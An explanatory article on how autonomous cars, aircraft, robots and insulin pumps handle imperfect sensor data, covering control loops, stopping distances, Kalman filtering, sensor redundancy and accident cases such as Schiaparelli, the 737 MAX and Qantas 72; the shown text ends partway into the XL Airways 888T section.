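# How AI controls cars, aircraft and robots safely when its sensor data are imperfect

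## How a machine senses, decides and acts in a continuous loop

Self-driving cars, aircraft on autopilot and warehouse robots all run on a control loop. Many times a second, the machine senses its surroundings, estimates what is happening, decides what to do and moves. Each movement changes what the sensors pick up next. Cameras lose detail in glare and darkness, radar picks up stray reflections, and every instrument has some error, so the software acts on an estimate of the world that may be wrong. Safety engineering in this field is largely about preventing injuries when that estimate is wrong.

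Control loops, such as a thermostat, are much older than computers. Software trained on data now does much of the sensing and deciding, in traffic, among people who never agreed to take part. Waymo reports that its cars have driven more than 200 million miles with no human driver, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for such vehicles. The rules require them to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

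### One pass through the loop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a van that has broken down 60 metres ahead. The cycle begins with measurement. Cameras record images, lidar times the return of laser pulses to get distances, radar does much the same with radio waves and also measures relative speed, and wheel sensors give the car's own speed. Software has to infer from these readings that a stationary van is 60 metres ahead. The result is the state estimate, the software's best current guess at positions, speeds and other quantities it cannot observe directly.

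*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) sets out the standard sequence for road vehicles, in which the car then predicts what everyone nearby will do over the next several seconds. The van will probably stay put, but a cyclist behind it may swing out. A planning program then chooses a path. Suppose it chooses to brake in lane and stop 5 metres short of the van. If the car needs half a second to begin slowing, it uses up 10 of its 60 metres, which leaves 45 for braking, and a steady deceleration of about 4.4 m/s² is enough. A control program turns that figure into a brake command. In the last step, the pads grip the discs, the tyres grip the road and the car slows. The sensors then take new readings and the cycle starts again.

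Because the loop repeats, it can correct for problems that nobody foresaw. Suppose the brake pads are worn and the car slows at only 4 m/s². After one second of braking, it is travelling at 16 m/s with 27 metres left. The same calculation now gives a required deceleration of 4.7 m/s², so the next commands apply the brakes harder.

But the loop can correct only the errors that its measurements reveal. Suppose every distance reading is 5 metres too long, a consistent error in one direction that engineers call a bias. The car brakes smoothly and all its figures agree with one another, but it stops with its bumper against the van. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) uses the term silent failure for cases like this, in which a system keeps running and appears confident although its picture of the world is wrong, and no software crash reveals the fault.

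The loop is also harder to test because each sensor reading depends on the machine's last action. If engineers test new driving software on recorded traffic, the other cars move as they did in the recording, whatever the software does. Waymo therefore relies on simulations in which the surrounding traffic reacts when the simulated car brakes or swerves.

### How much room the car needs

Latency is the time from an event in the world to the machine's physical response. It includes taking the reading, computing and building up brake pressure, and until it has passed the car carries on at full speed. Braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a then takes v/a seconds, at an average speed of v/2, and so covers v²/(2a). With τ for latency:

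stopping distance = v × τ + v² / (2a)

At 20 m/s, with a latency of 0.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s², a car travels 10 metres before it starts to slow and another 28.6 metres before it stops, a total of 38.6 metres. Each further 0.1 seconds of latency adds 2 metres. If an obstacle stands exactly 38.6 metres away, a car that reacts 0.1 seconds later hits it at 5.3 m/s (19 km/h). Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the same car needs 134 metres to stop from 40 m/s. On a slippery road that halves the available deceleration, it needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s.

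Road designers do the same calculation for human drivers, with more cautious assumptions. US design criteria described by FHWA, the federal highway agency, allow 2.5 seconds for a driver to perceive and react. *Stopping Sight Distance*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), recommends a deceleration of 11.2 feet per second squared (3.4 m/s²), which about 90% of drivers exceed. At 20 m/s, these figures give a stopping distance of 109 metres. This is not directly comparable with the machine's 38.6 metres, because the road figures allow for slow drivers and wet surfaces, while the shorter distance assumes good grip and software that recognises the obstacle promptly.

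The calculation also accounts for sensor error. Or's method adds a safety margin to the stopping distance and subtracts the possible measurement error from the clearance before comparing the two. In his example, a warehouse robot moves at 1.2 m/s with a latency of 0.25 seconds, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and keeps a margin of 0.2 metres, so it needs 0.95 metres. If something blocks its view and it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, it should not carry out the planned movement, however high the planning model's confidence. Likewise, for the car, a measured gap of 40 metres that could be wrong by 2 metres counts as 38, which is already too short.

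### Where the learned parts sit

In classical control software, an engineer writes the rule. For example, the braking calculation gives the required deceleration as v² divided by twice the distance left, where v is the car's speed. Engineers can read that rule, work out its output for a given input, and prove that the car will stop in time if the speed, distance and grip are what the formula assumes.

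A learned component gets its behaviour from training on data, not from a written description of, say, what a van looks like. Training adjusts a network's numerical weights, often many millions of them, until its answers fit the examples. Engineers cannot read the weights as rules, so they judge the network mainly by testing it, and good test results do not show how it will behave in a scene unlike any it trained on. The network's own confidence does not show this either because, as Or stresses, a model can rate an unsafe action as highly probable. The network does not normally keep learning on the road. In its summary of a UN document on AI in vehicles, GlobalAutoRegs notes that retraining a regulated safety system produces a new version, which the manufacturer must validate again.

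Developers disagree about how much of the loop should be learned from data. In a modular design, separate programs handle recognition, prediction, planning and control. Recognition is nearly always learned and prediction often is, while engineers may still write much of the planning and control by hand. According to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), this design lets teams develop each part independently. It also makes faults easier to trace. Its weakness is in how the parts work together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that engineers may tune a recognition program to a detection score that has little to do with good planning. Such a score could count a missed car in a distant parking bay the same as a missed van in the lane ahead.

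End-to-end designs train the whole chain, from sensing to action, towards the final driving behaviour. In the purest version, one network turns camera images into steering commands. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies building end-to-end networks. The label is used loosely, however, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* argues that many systems called end-to-end keep a good deal of internal structure.

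*Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a system with three learned components. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. A slower one interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an otherwise clear lane. The third predicts what other road users will do and generates possible paths for the car. Engineers train these components together, but the system also produces explicit lists of objects and road features, and a separate layer checks every proposed path before the car follows it.

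Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standards at its scale. Waymo has an interest in that conclusion, since demanding standards favour the company with the longest record, and its post offers no figures for the comparison. Part of the argument holds without figures, because if a network outputs only a steering angle, other software has no intermediate result to check and investigators have little to examine after a crash. Waymo's checking layer is also AI-based, though, so some of the difficulty is not removed but moved to that layer.

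### Errors, conditions and responsibility

A false alarm occurs when the system acts on a hazard that is not there, as when a car brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag and is hit from behind. A miss occurs when the system fails to act on a real hazard. Making a detector more sensitive generally reduces misses but increases false alarms. Even tiny error rates matter because the loop repeats so often. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so if each carries a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, the car will make a needless emergency stop about once every 28 hours of driving.

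These rates depend heavily on conditions, so developers restrict each system to the conditions they designed it for, called its operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular road features. A robotaxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, below a certain speed and without snow.

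Who has to catch a miss depends on the type of system. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the familiar "levels", starts from the driving task: steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. Choosing the destination is not part of it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a crash-reporting order from the US road safety regulator, uses the same levels:

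- A driver assistance system is Level 1 or 2. Level 1 helps with either steering or speed, and Level 2 can control both at once. The human must stay fully engaged throughout.
- An automated driving system is Level 3, 4 or 5, and can perform the whole driving task. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody need be, within the system's limits, and Level 5 has no such limits.

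SAE International assigns a car's automation level by the role its designers gave the human, not by how smoothly the car drives. A driver who stops watching the road therefore still has the job of driving and is neglecting it. Automatic emergency braking has no level because it acts only briefly. Level 2 systems are already in millions of vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. CTV News reported that the new UN rules do not cover these systems.

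### Why a chatbot's safeguards do not carry over

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, point out that a robot's surroundings keep changing while its model computes. A chatbot can take ten seconds to answer because the question stays the same. They cite a robot model that took 321 milliseconds to produce its output, even after its developers had optimised it for speed. A car at 20 m/s covers 6.4 metres in that time.

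Waiting is therefore itself an action. If the planning software sends no new command, the car keeps following its last one, towards the van at 20 m/s. A chatbot that is unsure can ask a question or decline to answer, which usually leaves things as they were, but the car must brake, swerve or continue, and each of these carries a risk.

Human review has the same problem. If a supervisor needs the 2.5 seconds that road designers allow for perception and reaction, the car travels 50 metres before the supervisor responds, when it could have stopped by itself in 38.6 metres. People therefore cannot approve each brake command, but they can still help with slower decisions, such as whether to follow a police officer's hand signals.

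Physical AI can also do damage that is hard to undo. Thirumalai told Axios that it has no refresh button. The difference is one of degree, since software agents that send payments or delete files can do lasting harm too. But an agent can usually hold a payment until someone approves it, and the money stays where it is in the meantime.

### What happens when the machine gives up

A car has the advantage that it can usually stop. SAE International uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the stable, stopped state that a vehicle is meant to reach when it cannot or should not continue. A stopped car may still be in danger, for example in the fast lane of a motorway, but stopping gives people time to think.

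An aircraft in flight cannot make itself safe by stopping, as a car often can. A fixed-wing aircraft needs air flowing over its wings to stay up, so it cannot halt while the software resolves two conflicting speed readings. An airliner can glide for many minutes without engine power, but a pilot or computer must fly it all the way to the ground. A small four-rotor drone has less time, and if its motors cut out at 50 metres, it hits the ground in a little over 3 seconds. Designers of aircraft controls therefore put much of their effort into keeping the loop running after a fault, whereas car designers can more often settle for bringing the car to a safe stop.

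The effects of stopping a ground robot depend on its design. A wheeled warehouse robot can stop much as a car does, but a two-legged robot that loses power in mid-stride falls over. A robot arm that goes limp may drop what it is holding, and one that locks in place may pin a person it is touching.

An automated insulin pump for people with diabetes takes a glucose reading and adjusts the dose every few minutes, so half a second of latency makes no difference. The danger is that insulin keeps lowering blood sugar for hours and cannot be removed from the body. If a sensor reads too high all evening, the pump may give several modest doses, each reasonable for its reading, and the person's blood sugar may not become dangerously low until the night. The controller has to account for insulin that is still active, or it will respond to the same high reading twice. Switching the pump off is safe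 for a while, but a person with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become seriously ill within hours. There is usually time to sound an alarm and for someone to check with a finger-prick test, provided the alarm wakes the person.

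## Estimating what is happening from noisy measurements

The car approaching the van has several instruments that measure something related to distance, each with its own errors. Software has to turn their readings into a state estimate before the car can decide what to do.

### What the sensors measure

A camera records the direction that light comes from, but not how far it has travelled. Software can work out distance by comparing images from two cameras mounted side by side, because a near object shifts more between the two images than a far one. With cameras 30 centimetres apart, a van 50 metres away might shift by only 6 pixels. If the software measures 5, it puts the van at 60 metres.

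Lidar measures distance more directly, by timing a laser pulse as it travels to the van and back. The trip takes about a third of a microsecond, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the result by 15 centimetres. Radar gets relative speed from the Doppler effect, in which an approaching object raises the frequency of the echo. It is usually less precise about direction, and an echo that bounces off a crash barrier on its way back can make an object appear where there is none.

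A satellite positioning receiver compares the arrival times of radio signals from at least four satellites to calculate its three coordinates and the error in its own clock. A timing error of ten nanoseconds adds 3 metres to the measured distance to a satellite. Buildings reflect the signals and tunnels block them.

Inertial sensors need no outside signal. Gyroscopes measure how fast the vehicle is turning and accelerometers measure how its speed is changing, often hundreds of times a second. Software adds up these readings to get heading, speed and position, so their errors accumulate too. If an accelerometer reads 0.05 m/s² too high, the calculated position is wrong by 2.5 metres after 10 seconds and by 90 metres after a minute.

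### How readings go wrong

| Error | What the readings do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Scatter around the true value | Lidar gives 50.02, 49.97 and 50.01 m for a van at 50 m |
| Bias | Stay wrong in the same direction | Every distance is 5 m too long |
| Drift | Move steadily further from the truth | A gyroscope's error changes as it warms up |
| Dropout | Stop arriving | The car loses satellite signals in a tunnel |
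| Delay | Arrive late and describe the past | At 20 m/s, a distance measured 0.1 s ago is 2 m too long |
| Saturation | Stick at the sensor's limit | A gyroscope with a limit of 100 degrees per second gives 100 when the true rate is 140 |
| Spike | Jump far away, then return | One stray radar echo puts an object at 30 m |

Averaging reduces random noise. If single readings are typically wrong by 1 metre and their errors are independent, the average of 100 readings is typically wrong by only 0.1 metres. Averaging does not reduce bias, so if every reading has the same 5-metre bias, the average has it too. Simple averaging is also too slow for a moving car. At ten readings a second, a car moving at 20 metres a second would travel 200 metres while collecting 100 readings. The software needs a way to use old readings that accounts for how far the car has moved since.

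### The Kalman filter

The usual method is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It stores an estimate and its variance, which is the average squared error to expect if the filter's assumptions hold. The square root of the variance, called the standard deviation, gives the rough size of a typical error. If the variance of a position estimate is 4 square metres, the estimate is typically wrong by about 2 metres. The filter repeats two steps.

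The filter first predicts the van's current distance. Suppose the last estimate put the van 52 metres away, with a variance of 3. In the next 0.1 seconds the car covers 2 metres, so the predicted distance is 50 metres. The measured speed may be slightly wrong and the van may have rolled a little, so the filter adds 1 to the variance, bringing it to 4.

The second step is to update. A new reading arrives, 47 metres with a variance of 1. The filter moves its prediction part of the way towards the reading, and the fraction it moves is called the gain:

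gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 50 + 0.8 × (47 − 50) = 47.6 m

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

These are the one-dimensional versions of the update equations in *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025).

The gain of 0.8 minimizes the variance of the combined estimate. If the errors in the prediction and the reading are independent, giving the reading a weight K produces an estimate with variance (1 − K)² × 4 + K² × 1. This reaches its minimum of 0.8 at K = 0.8, compared with 1.25 for an even split, 1 for the reading alone and 4 for the prediction alone.

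In a real car, the filter tracks several quantities at once, and a measurement of one can correct its estimates of the others. If the measured distance keeps coming out shorter than predicted, the car is probably closing faster than the filter assumed, so the filter also raises its estimate of the closing speed. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors work together in this way. The inertial sensors supply frequent predictions, and each satellite fix corrects the drift that has built up in them.

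With the same assumptions in every cycle, the gain and the variance in the example both settle at about 0.62. This basic filter calculates both from the noise figures that engineers gave it, so its confidence in the estimate is the same whether the readings agree with its predictions or contradict them.

### When a reading looks impossible

Engineers therefore usually add a separate test for readings that are too far from the prediction. The difference between the reading and the prediction should have a variance of 4 + 1 = 5, or a standard deviation of 2.24 metres. A common rule is to accept readings within three standard deviations of the prediction, here 43.3 to 56.7 metres. The reading of 47 metres is well within this range.

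Suppose the reading is 30 metres instead. It is 20 metres short of the prediction, almost nine standard deviations, and random noise would practically never produce such a gap. The filter therefore fails the reading on the test, discards it and keeps its prediction of 50 metres. Without the test, it would move its estimate to 34 metres and still give a variance of 0.8, placing the van with little uncertainty where there is nothing.

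That is the right treatment for a stray echo, but a person who has just stepped out from behind a parked car 30 metres ahead would produce the same reading. The calculation shows only that the reading is very unlikely to be a normal measurement of the van, not whether something else is there. No threshold can distinguish a real surprise from a sensor fault using a single distance.

Instead of discarding the reading, the software can start a new track, which is a stored history for a possible second object. If the next readings are 28 and 26 metres, the gap is closing at the car's own speed, so something is probably standing in the road. Waiting for those two readings takes 0.2 seconds. With the latency and hard braking assumed earlier, a car that reacts to the first reading still hits the person at about 39 km/h, while a car that waits for the other two hits at 48 km/h. But a car that brakes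 hard for every isolated echo will make many needless emergency stops. One compromise is to slow gently at the first reading and brake hard only if the next one is consistent with it.

Rejecting readings can also prolong a filter's mistake. Suppose the van really is 30 metres away and the estimate of 50 is wrong. The filter then rejects correct readings. The variance of its estimate grows by 1 in each cycle without an accepted reading, which widens the acceptance range, but a 20-metre gap passes the test only after 40 more cycles. That takes 4 seconds, in which the car would travel 80 metres. Engineers can have the software restart the estimate after several rejections in a row, provided the rejected readings agree with one another.

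### What filtering cannot repair

A constant bias, like the 5-metre error that earlier brought the car up against the van, can pass all these tests. The filter bases its predictions on past readings with the same error, so its estimate converges on the wrong distance with a small variance. Detecting the error requires another source of information, such as a second sensor without the same bias.

If a filter assumes the wrong noise level, a reading can make its estimate worse. Suppose the reading of 47 metres really had a variance of 9, not 1. The filter would still apply a gain of 0.8 and calculate a variance of 0.8, but the true variance of its estimate would be 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 9, or about 5.9. The prediction alone had a variance of 4, so the car would have done better to ignore the reading. With the correct noise variance, the gain would have been 0.31 and the estimate's variance 2.8.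 Engineers can catch this mistake by recording the gaps between predictions and readings over many cycles. If the gaps have a variance of 13 when the assumptions imply 5, at least one assumption is wrong.

The amount of uncertainty may also change from minute to minute. *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (Lin and Egerstedt, 2026) gives the examples of fog, which makes measurements less certain, and slippery ground, which makes the machine's motion less certain. Designers could assume the worst conditions all the time, but the machine would then be needlessly cautious on a clear, dry day.

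Walia and colleagues simulated a vehicle that had to follow a winding path using readings of its sideways position that were on average 10% too large, so the error grew with distance from the centre line. They compared a standard filter, which assumed fixed noise, with one that modelled the growing error. The standard filter's tracking error was about ten times as large, yet the variance it calculated was less than half that of the other filter. In about 14% of runs with the standard filter, the vehicle could not get back to the safe region, while no runs failed with the other filter.

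Much of that difference comes from the set-up. Walia and colleagues gave the vehicle a reading only once every ten seconds to exaggerate the effect, and they gave the better filter the exact form of the simulated error. The experiment also does not isolate the effect of changing noise, because a consistent 10% overestimate is largely a bias. It does show that a filter's calculated confidence can be highest when its estimate is least accurate.

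### The Schiaparelli landing

In October 2016 the European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli test lander on Mars after one sensor briefly saturated. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), the parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km, when the lander was travelling at 1,730 km/h. The lander then began to swing roughly 2.5 times a second, and for a moment it turned faster than its inertial unit could measure.

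The lander calculated its attitude, the direction it was pointing, by adding up rotation rates. According to the published inquiry report, *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), when the unit signalled saturation, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate and kept adding that rate for as long as the signal lasted. The lander was actually swinging back and forth. By the end, the estimated attitude was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software was operating as if the lander were nearly upside down.

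The duration of the saturation signal mattered most. The engineers believed it would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had checked this when they accepted the unit. *European Mars Lander Crash Caused by 1-Second Glitch*, on the news site Space.com, reports that the signal lasted one second. At the same rate of error, a 15-millisecond signal would have shifted the estimate by only two or three degrees, and the inquiry concluded that the landing would then probably have succeeded.

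About a minute later, the lander switched on its radar, which worked properly. The radar measured distance along the lander's own axis, so to get altitude the software multiplied that distance by the cosine of the tilt from vertical. The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a measured distance of 4 kilometres would become an altitude of about −3.9 kilometres.

The software compared the radar with the inertial estimate, and the two disagreed for more than five seconds. But its designers had planned only for a faulty radar, and had reasoned that the lander could not land without radar. After the time limit, the software therefore used the radar distance anyway and combined it with the wrong attitude. The calculated altitude was below zero, so the lander released its parachute. It fired its braking thrusters for three seconds, switched them off at an altitude of 3.7 kilometres, and hit the ground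 at about 150 metres per second.

The radar echoes were evidence against the attitude estimate, since an upside-down lander would not have had its antennas facing the ground. The inquiry recommended simple checks, for example that altitude cannot be negative and cannot fall from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second. Such a check would have exposed the error but would not have determined what the lander should do next, so Tolker-Nielsen also recommends backup modes for landing with degraded information. The inquiry board believed that the lander could still have landed softly by using its radar to work out which way was down.

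The saturation was also foreseeable. When NASA engineers simulated the parachute opening with a more detailed model, the rotation exceeded the sensor's limit in many runs. ESA's project had relied on many randomised simulations, but its parachute model left out changes in canopy area. The inquiry said those changes alone could explain the fast rotation, so more runs of the same model would not have revealed the problem.

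### Glucose sensors and insulin pumps

An automated insulin pump's glucose measurements are delayed even when everything works. Its sensor measures glucose in the fluid between the cells under the skin, which lags blood glucose by some minutes. If blood glucose is falling by 2 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) each minute and the lag is 10 minutes, the reading is 20 mg/dL too high at a time when the person needs less insulin. Software can compensate by projecting the trend forward, but this magnifies noise, because a small error in the estimated slope becomes a larger error ten minutes ahead.

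Faulty sensors add other errors. Some of Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 glucose sensors gave readings that were too low for extended periods, and in February 2026 the US medical regulator, the FDA, placed their recall in its most serious class. By 7 January, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the problem, according to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*. These reports do not prove that the sensor caused each injury. Abbott (2025) traced the fault to one production line and said it affected about 3 million sensors in the US, though none of the seven deaths occurred in the US.

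The harm the FDA describes comes through people's own decisions, such as eating too much carbohydrate or skipping insulin. A pump that adjusted doses from the same low readings would also tend to give too little insulin. Users were advised to check with a blood glucose meter when the readings did not match their symptoms, which works only if they notice a mismatch.

A software defect in handling sensor dropouts led to a separate recall in 2025. When some Tandem pumps lost contact with the sensor, they had to estimate the trend across the gap. They calculated it wrongly if the reading at either end was above 255 mg/dL, and could then give too much or too little insulin (FDA, *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology*, 2025). The notice covers only 63 pumps. Tandem told users to switch off automatic adjustment so that the pump would follow their pre-set doses.

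Another recall, in March 2026, involved the iLet pump, which responded to delayed readings by switching to a mode that does not use the sensor (FDA, *Class 2 Device Recall iLet ACE Pump*, 2026). It kept giving background insulin and the meal doses that users requested, but it no longer corrected high glucose or cut insulin when glucose was low unless the user entered a blood measurement. Ignoring stale data is sensible, but here it also removed the feedback meant to protect the user. The following month, Dexcom warned users that its G7 phone app could display a series of old glucose values before the current one and could delay alerts. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Dexcom G7 Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2026) attributes this to a low-priority file check that delayed the processing of new readings.

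In November 2026, the French regulator published a recall of a few hundred FreeStyle Libre 2 Plus sensors that could give incorrect, delayed or missing readings, according to VIDAL's *Capteurs FREESTYLE LIBRE 2 PLUS*. Abbott had received no reports of harm by 6 November.

A false alarm from a pump's own fault detector can also be dangerous. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) reports that certain Tandem Mobi pumps falsely detected blockages and stopped delivering insulin. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by 28 October 2026. After each false alarm, the pump stays off until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery, so someone who sleeps through it may get no insulin until morning.

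## Redundant sensors and the faults that defeat them

Filtering doesn't remove a constant bias, but a second sensor can reveal it. Suppose the car's lidar reads 5 metres too long and puts the van at 55 metres, while its radar puts the van at 50. If the lidar's random errors are typically 0.1 metres and the radar's 0.5, the gap between the two readings should have a standard deviation of about 0.5 metres. The actual gap is ten times that, so at least one sensor is wrong.

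Comparing two sensors that disagree does not show which one is wrong. A car can often get round this by using the shorter distance, because stopping 5 metres early is usually harmless. An aircraft may have no such cautious choice. Pushing the nose down unnecessarily can fly it into the ground, and failing to push it down when the wings are about to lose lift can be just as deadly.

### Comparison, voting and medians

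A machine with two sensors for the same quantity can detect a fault when they disagree, but it usually then has to switch off whatever depends on them or hand over to a person. These shutdowns and handovers happen more often than a single sensor would fail, because a fault in either sensor can cause one. If each sensor fails on 1 trip in 10,000, the pair will disagree on about 2 trips in 10,000.

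A third sensor lets the machine keep operating when one sensor is wrong. In two-out-of-three voting, the machine accepts the answer that at least two sensors give and ignores any that disagrees. Measured distances rarely match exactly, so engineers often use the median, which is the middle value. If the sensors put the van at 50.2, 49.9 and 30 metres, the average is 43.4 metres but the median is 49.9.

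If one of three readings is wrong, even wildly wrong, the median is either a good reading or a bad one that lies between the two good ones and so does little harm. A second bad reading can remove this protection. If the van is 50 metres away and the sensors read 50, 31 and 30 metres, the median is 31.

Voting software usually also excludes a sensor whose readings differ from the others by more than a set amount for longer than a set time. If the permitted difference is too small, the software excludes healthy sensors that differ slightly, and if it is too large, the software misses a moderate bias. A long waiting time avoids excluding a sensor for one stray reading, but the machine may act on false readings while it waits.

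Sensors of different types allow another check, because physics links the quantities they measure. Suppose the car brakes on ice at 20 m/s and all four wheels lock within 0.1 seconds. The four wheel-speed sensors then all read zero while the car slides on at nearly 20 m/s, so a vote among them would give the wrong speed. Stopping the car that quickly would require a deceleration of 200 m/s², more than 20 times what tyres can produce on a dry road. An accelerometer reading of 1 m/s² is enough to show that the wheel speeds are wrong.

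### Why a third sensor may add almost nothing

The locked wheels are an example of a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail or give false readings at once. Even if only a small share of failures are of this kind, the chance of all the parts failing together is higher than the product of their individual failure probabilities.

Suppose each of two sensors fails on 1 trip in 10,000. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail on the same trip is

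1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 100 million

Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures come from a cause that also disables the other. The probability of a shared failure is

0.05 × 1/10,000 = 1 in 200,000

Independent coincidences add slightly to this, but the total is still about 500 times the original figure. A third identical sensor hardly changes it, provided the shared cause affects all three:

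| Sensors | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, with 5% shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 200,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 trillion | About 1 in 200,000 |

The third sensor still lets the machine keep working after one ordinary failure. But to make a joint failure less likely, engineers have to make each sensor more reliable or reduce the share of failures with a common cause. They can reduce that share by using different sensor types, power supplies, mounting positions and maintenance staff.

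The 5% is the least certain number in the calculation. Joint failures are too rare for most manufacturers to count, so engineers usually estimate the share from checklists and experience. Industrial safety calculations commonly use values between 1% and 10%, and the choice within that range can change the answer tenfold.

Four aircraft cases show how redundancy can fail. All four involved conventional software, not AI, and all concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the airflow breaks away from the wing and the aircraft stalls, losing much of its lift. A small vane on the outside of the fuselage usually measures the angle by turning with the airflow.

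### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a system called MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing had added MCAS because the aircraft's new engines tended to raise the nose at high angles of attack. When the angle was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

After two crashes, Boeing changed the logic, and the US aviation regulator approved the new version in November 2020:

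| | Original MCAS | Redesigned MCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One angle-of-attack sensor | Both sensors; it switches off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| When it acts | The angle reads too high, with the flaps up and the autopilot off | The same, but only if the sensors agree |
| Repetition | Again 5 seconds after the pilots stop correcting it, if the reading is still high | Once each time the angle becomes too high |
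| Strength | Up to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement each time, which could add up | Never more than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the control column |

The left sensor on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, was a replacement fitted the day before the crash. It had an undetected bias of 21 degrees, according to Keneally (2019), in *Indonesian aviation authority releases report on the Lion Air crash*. Normally, pushing the nose down lowers the sensor's reading and MCAS stops. With this bias, the sensor would have read 21 degrees even at a true angle of zero, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The pilots countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died.

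The Indonesian investigators listed 89 findings. Bellamy (2019) reports that, besides the sensor, they blamed poor reporting by pilots, inadequate training and a breakdown in the oversight of certification.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people. Its left sensor had failed just after take-off. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had broken the sensor's vane, as Fear of Landing's *The BEA Weighs In* recounts. Ethiopia's investigators blamed an electrical fault. Either way, the fault affected one side of the aircraft, and comparing that side's readings with the other's would have revealed it.

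Switching MCAS off when its two sensors disagree is reasonable because the 737 MAX can fly without it. The aircraft loses some protection near a stall, but that matters only if it approaches a stall on the same flight. Comparing the sensors would not reveal a fault if both read 10 degrees too high, so Europe's regulator also asked Boeing for a third value, which software would calculate from other measurements.

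Warning the pilots is a weaker safeguard than changing what the computer does. On the older 737-800, the message that the angle-of-attack sensors disagree appears only after their readings have differed by more than 10 degrees for ten seconds, according to Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)*. On the 737 MAX, the equivalent message worked only if the airline had bought an optional display, and Lion Air had not bought it.

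### Qantas 72

An aircraft that compares three sensors can still act on bad data from one of them. On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at about 11 kilometres near Western Australia when it suddenly pitched down. The movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. It injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously, according to *In-flight upset* (2011) by the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later.

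The Airbus A330 had three units supplying air data, each with its own angle-of-attack sensor. One unit began sending brief false values, probably because its processor was attaching the label for one quantity to the value of another. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees, but some of the false values were 50.6 degrees. The median of the three units' values would have been close to 2.3 degrees.

Airbus's flight computers averaged sensors 1 and 2, and compared both with the median of all three to catch faults. Airbus had good reason not to use the median instead. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. If the aircraft was flying slightly sideways, the two on the right could both be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left.

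According to the ATSB, after a large deviation the computers stopped using the current readings and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a sensor's reading stayed wrong for more than one second, the computers excluded its unit for the rest of the flight. Otherwise, they took a new average of sensors 1 and 2 after the 1.2 seconds. For that one sample, they didn't compare the sensors with the median or limit how fast the average could change.

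Two spikes could therefore get through if they had the right timing. The first lasted less than a second, so the computers did not exclude the unit. Another was present exactly when the 1.2 seconds ended, and the computers calculated

(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees

They treated this as an approaching stall and moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the tail, 10 degrees in the nose-down direction. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' control sticks had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

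The spare computers did not help, because they ran the same logic. The A330 had three primary flight computers, each with two channels that checked one another. Airbus had different teams write the software for the two channels to guard against coding mistakes, but both teams worked from the same specification, which contained the gap. A different computer had taken over by the time the second dive began.

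The ATSB found no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. One case in 28 million hours is about 3.6 per 100 million, which was within the limit certification rules set for an event this severe. The design had passed reviews, simulations and tests in the early 1990s, but the people doing them had not fully considered repeated spikes from one unit. Airbus has since redesigned the algorithm.

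### XL Airways 888T

Airbus had foreseen another way the A330's computers could end up using wrong data. If two units went wrong at the same time by similar amounts, the software would exclude the third, correct one. Airbus judged this "extremely improbable", meaning that it was expected less than once in a billion flight hours.

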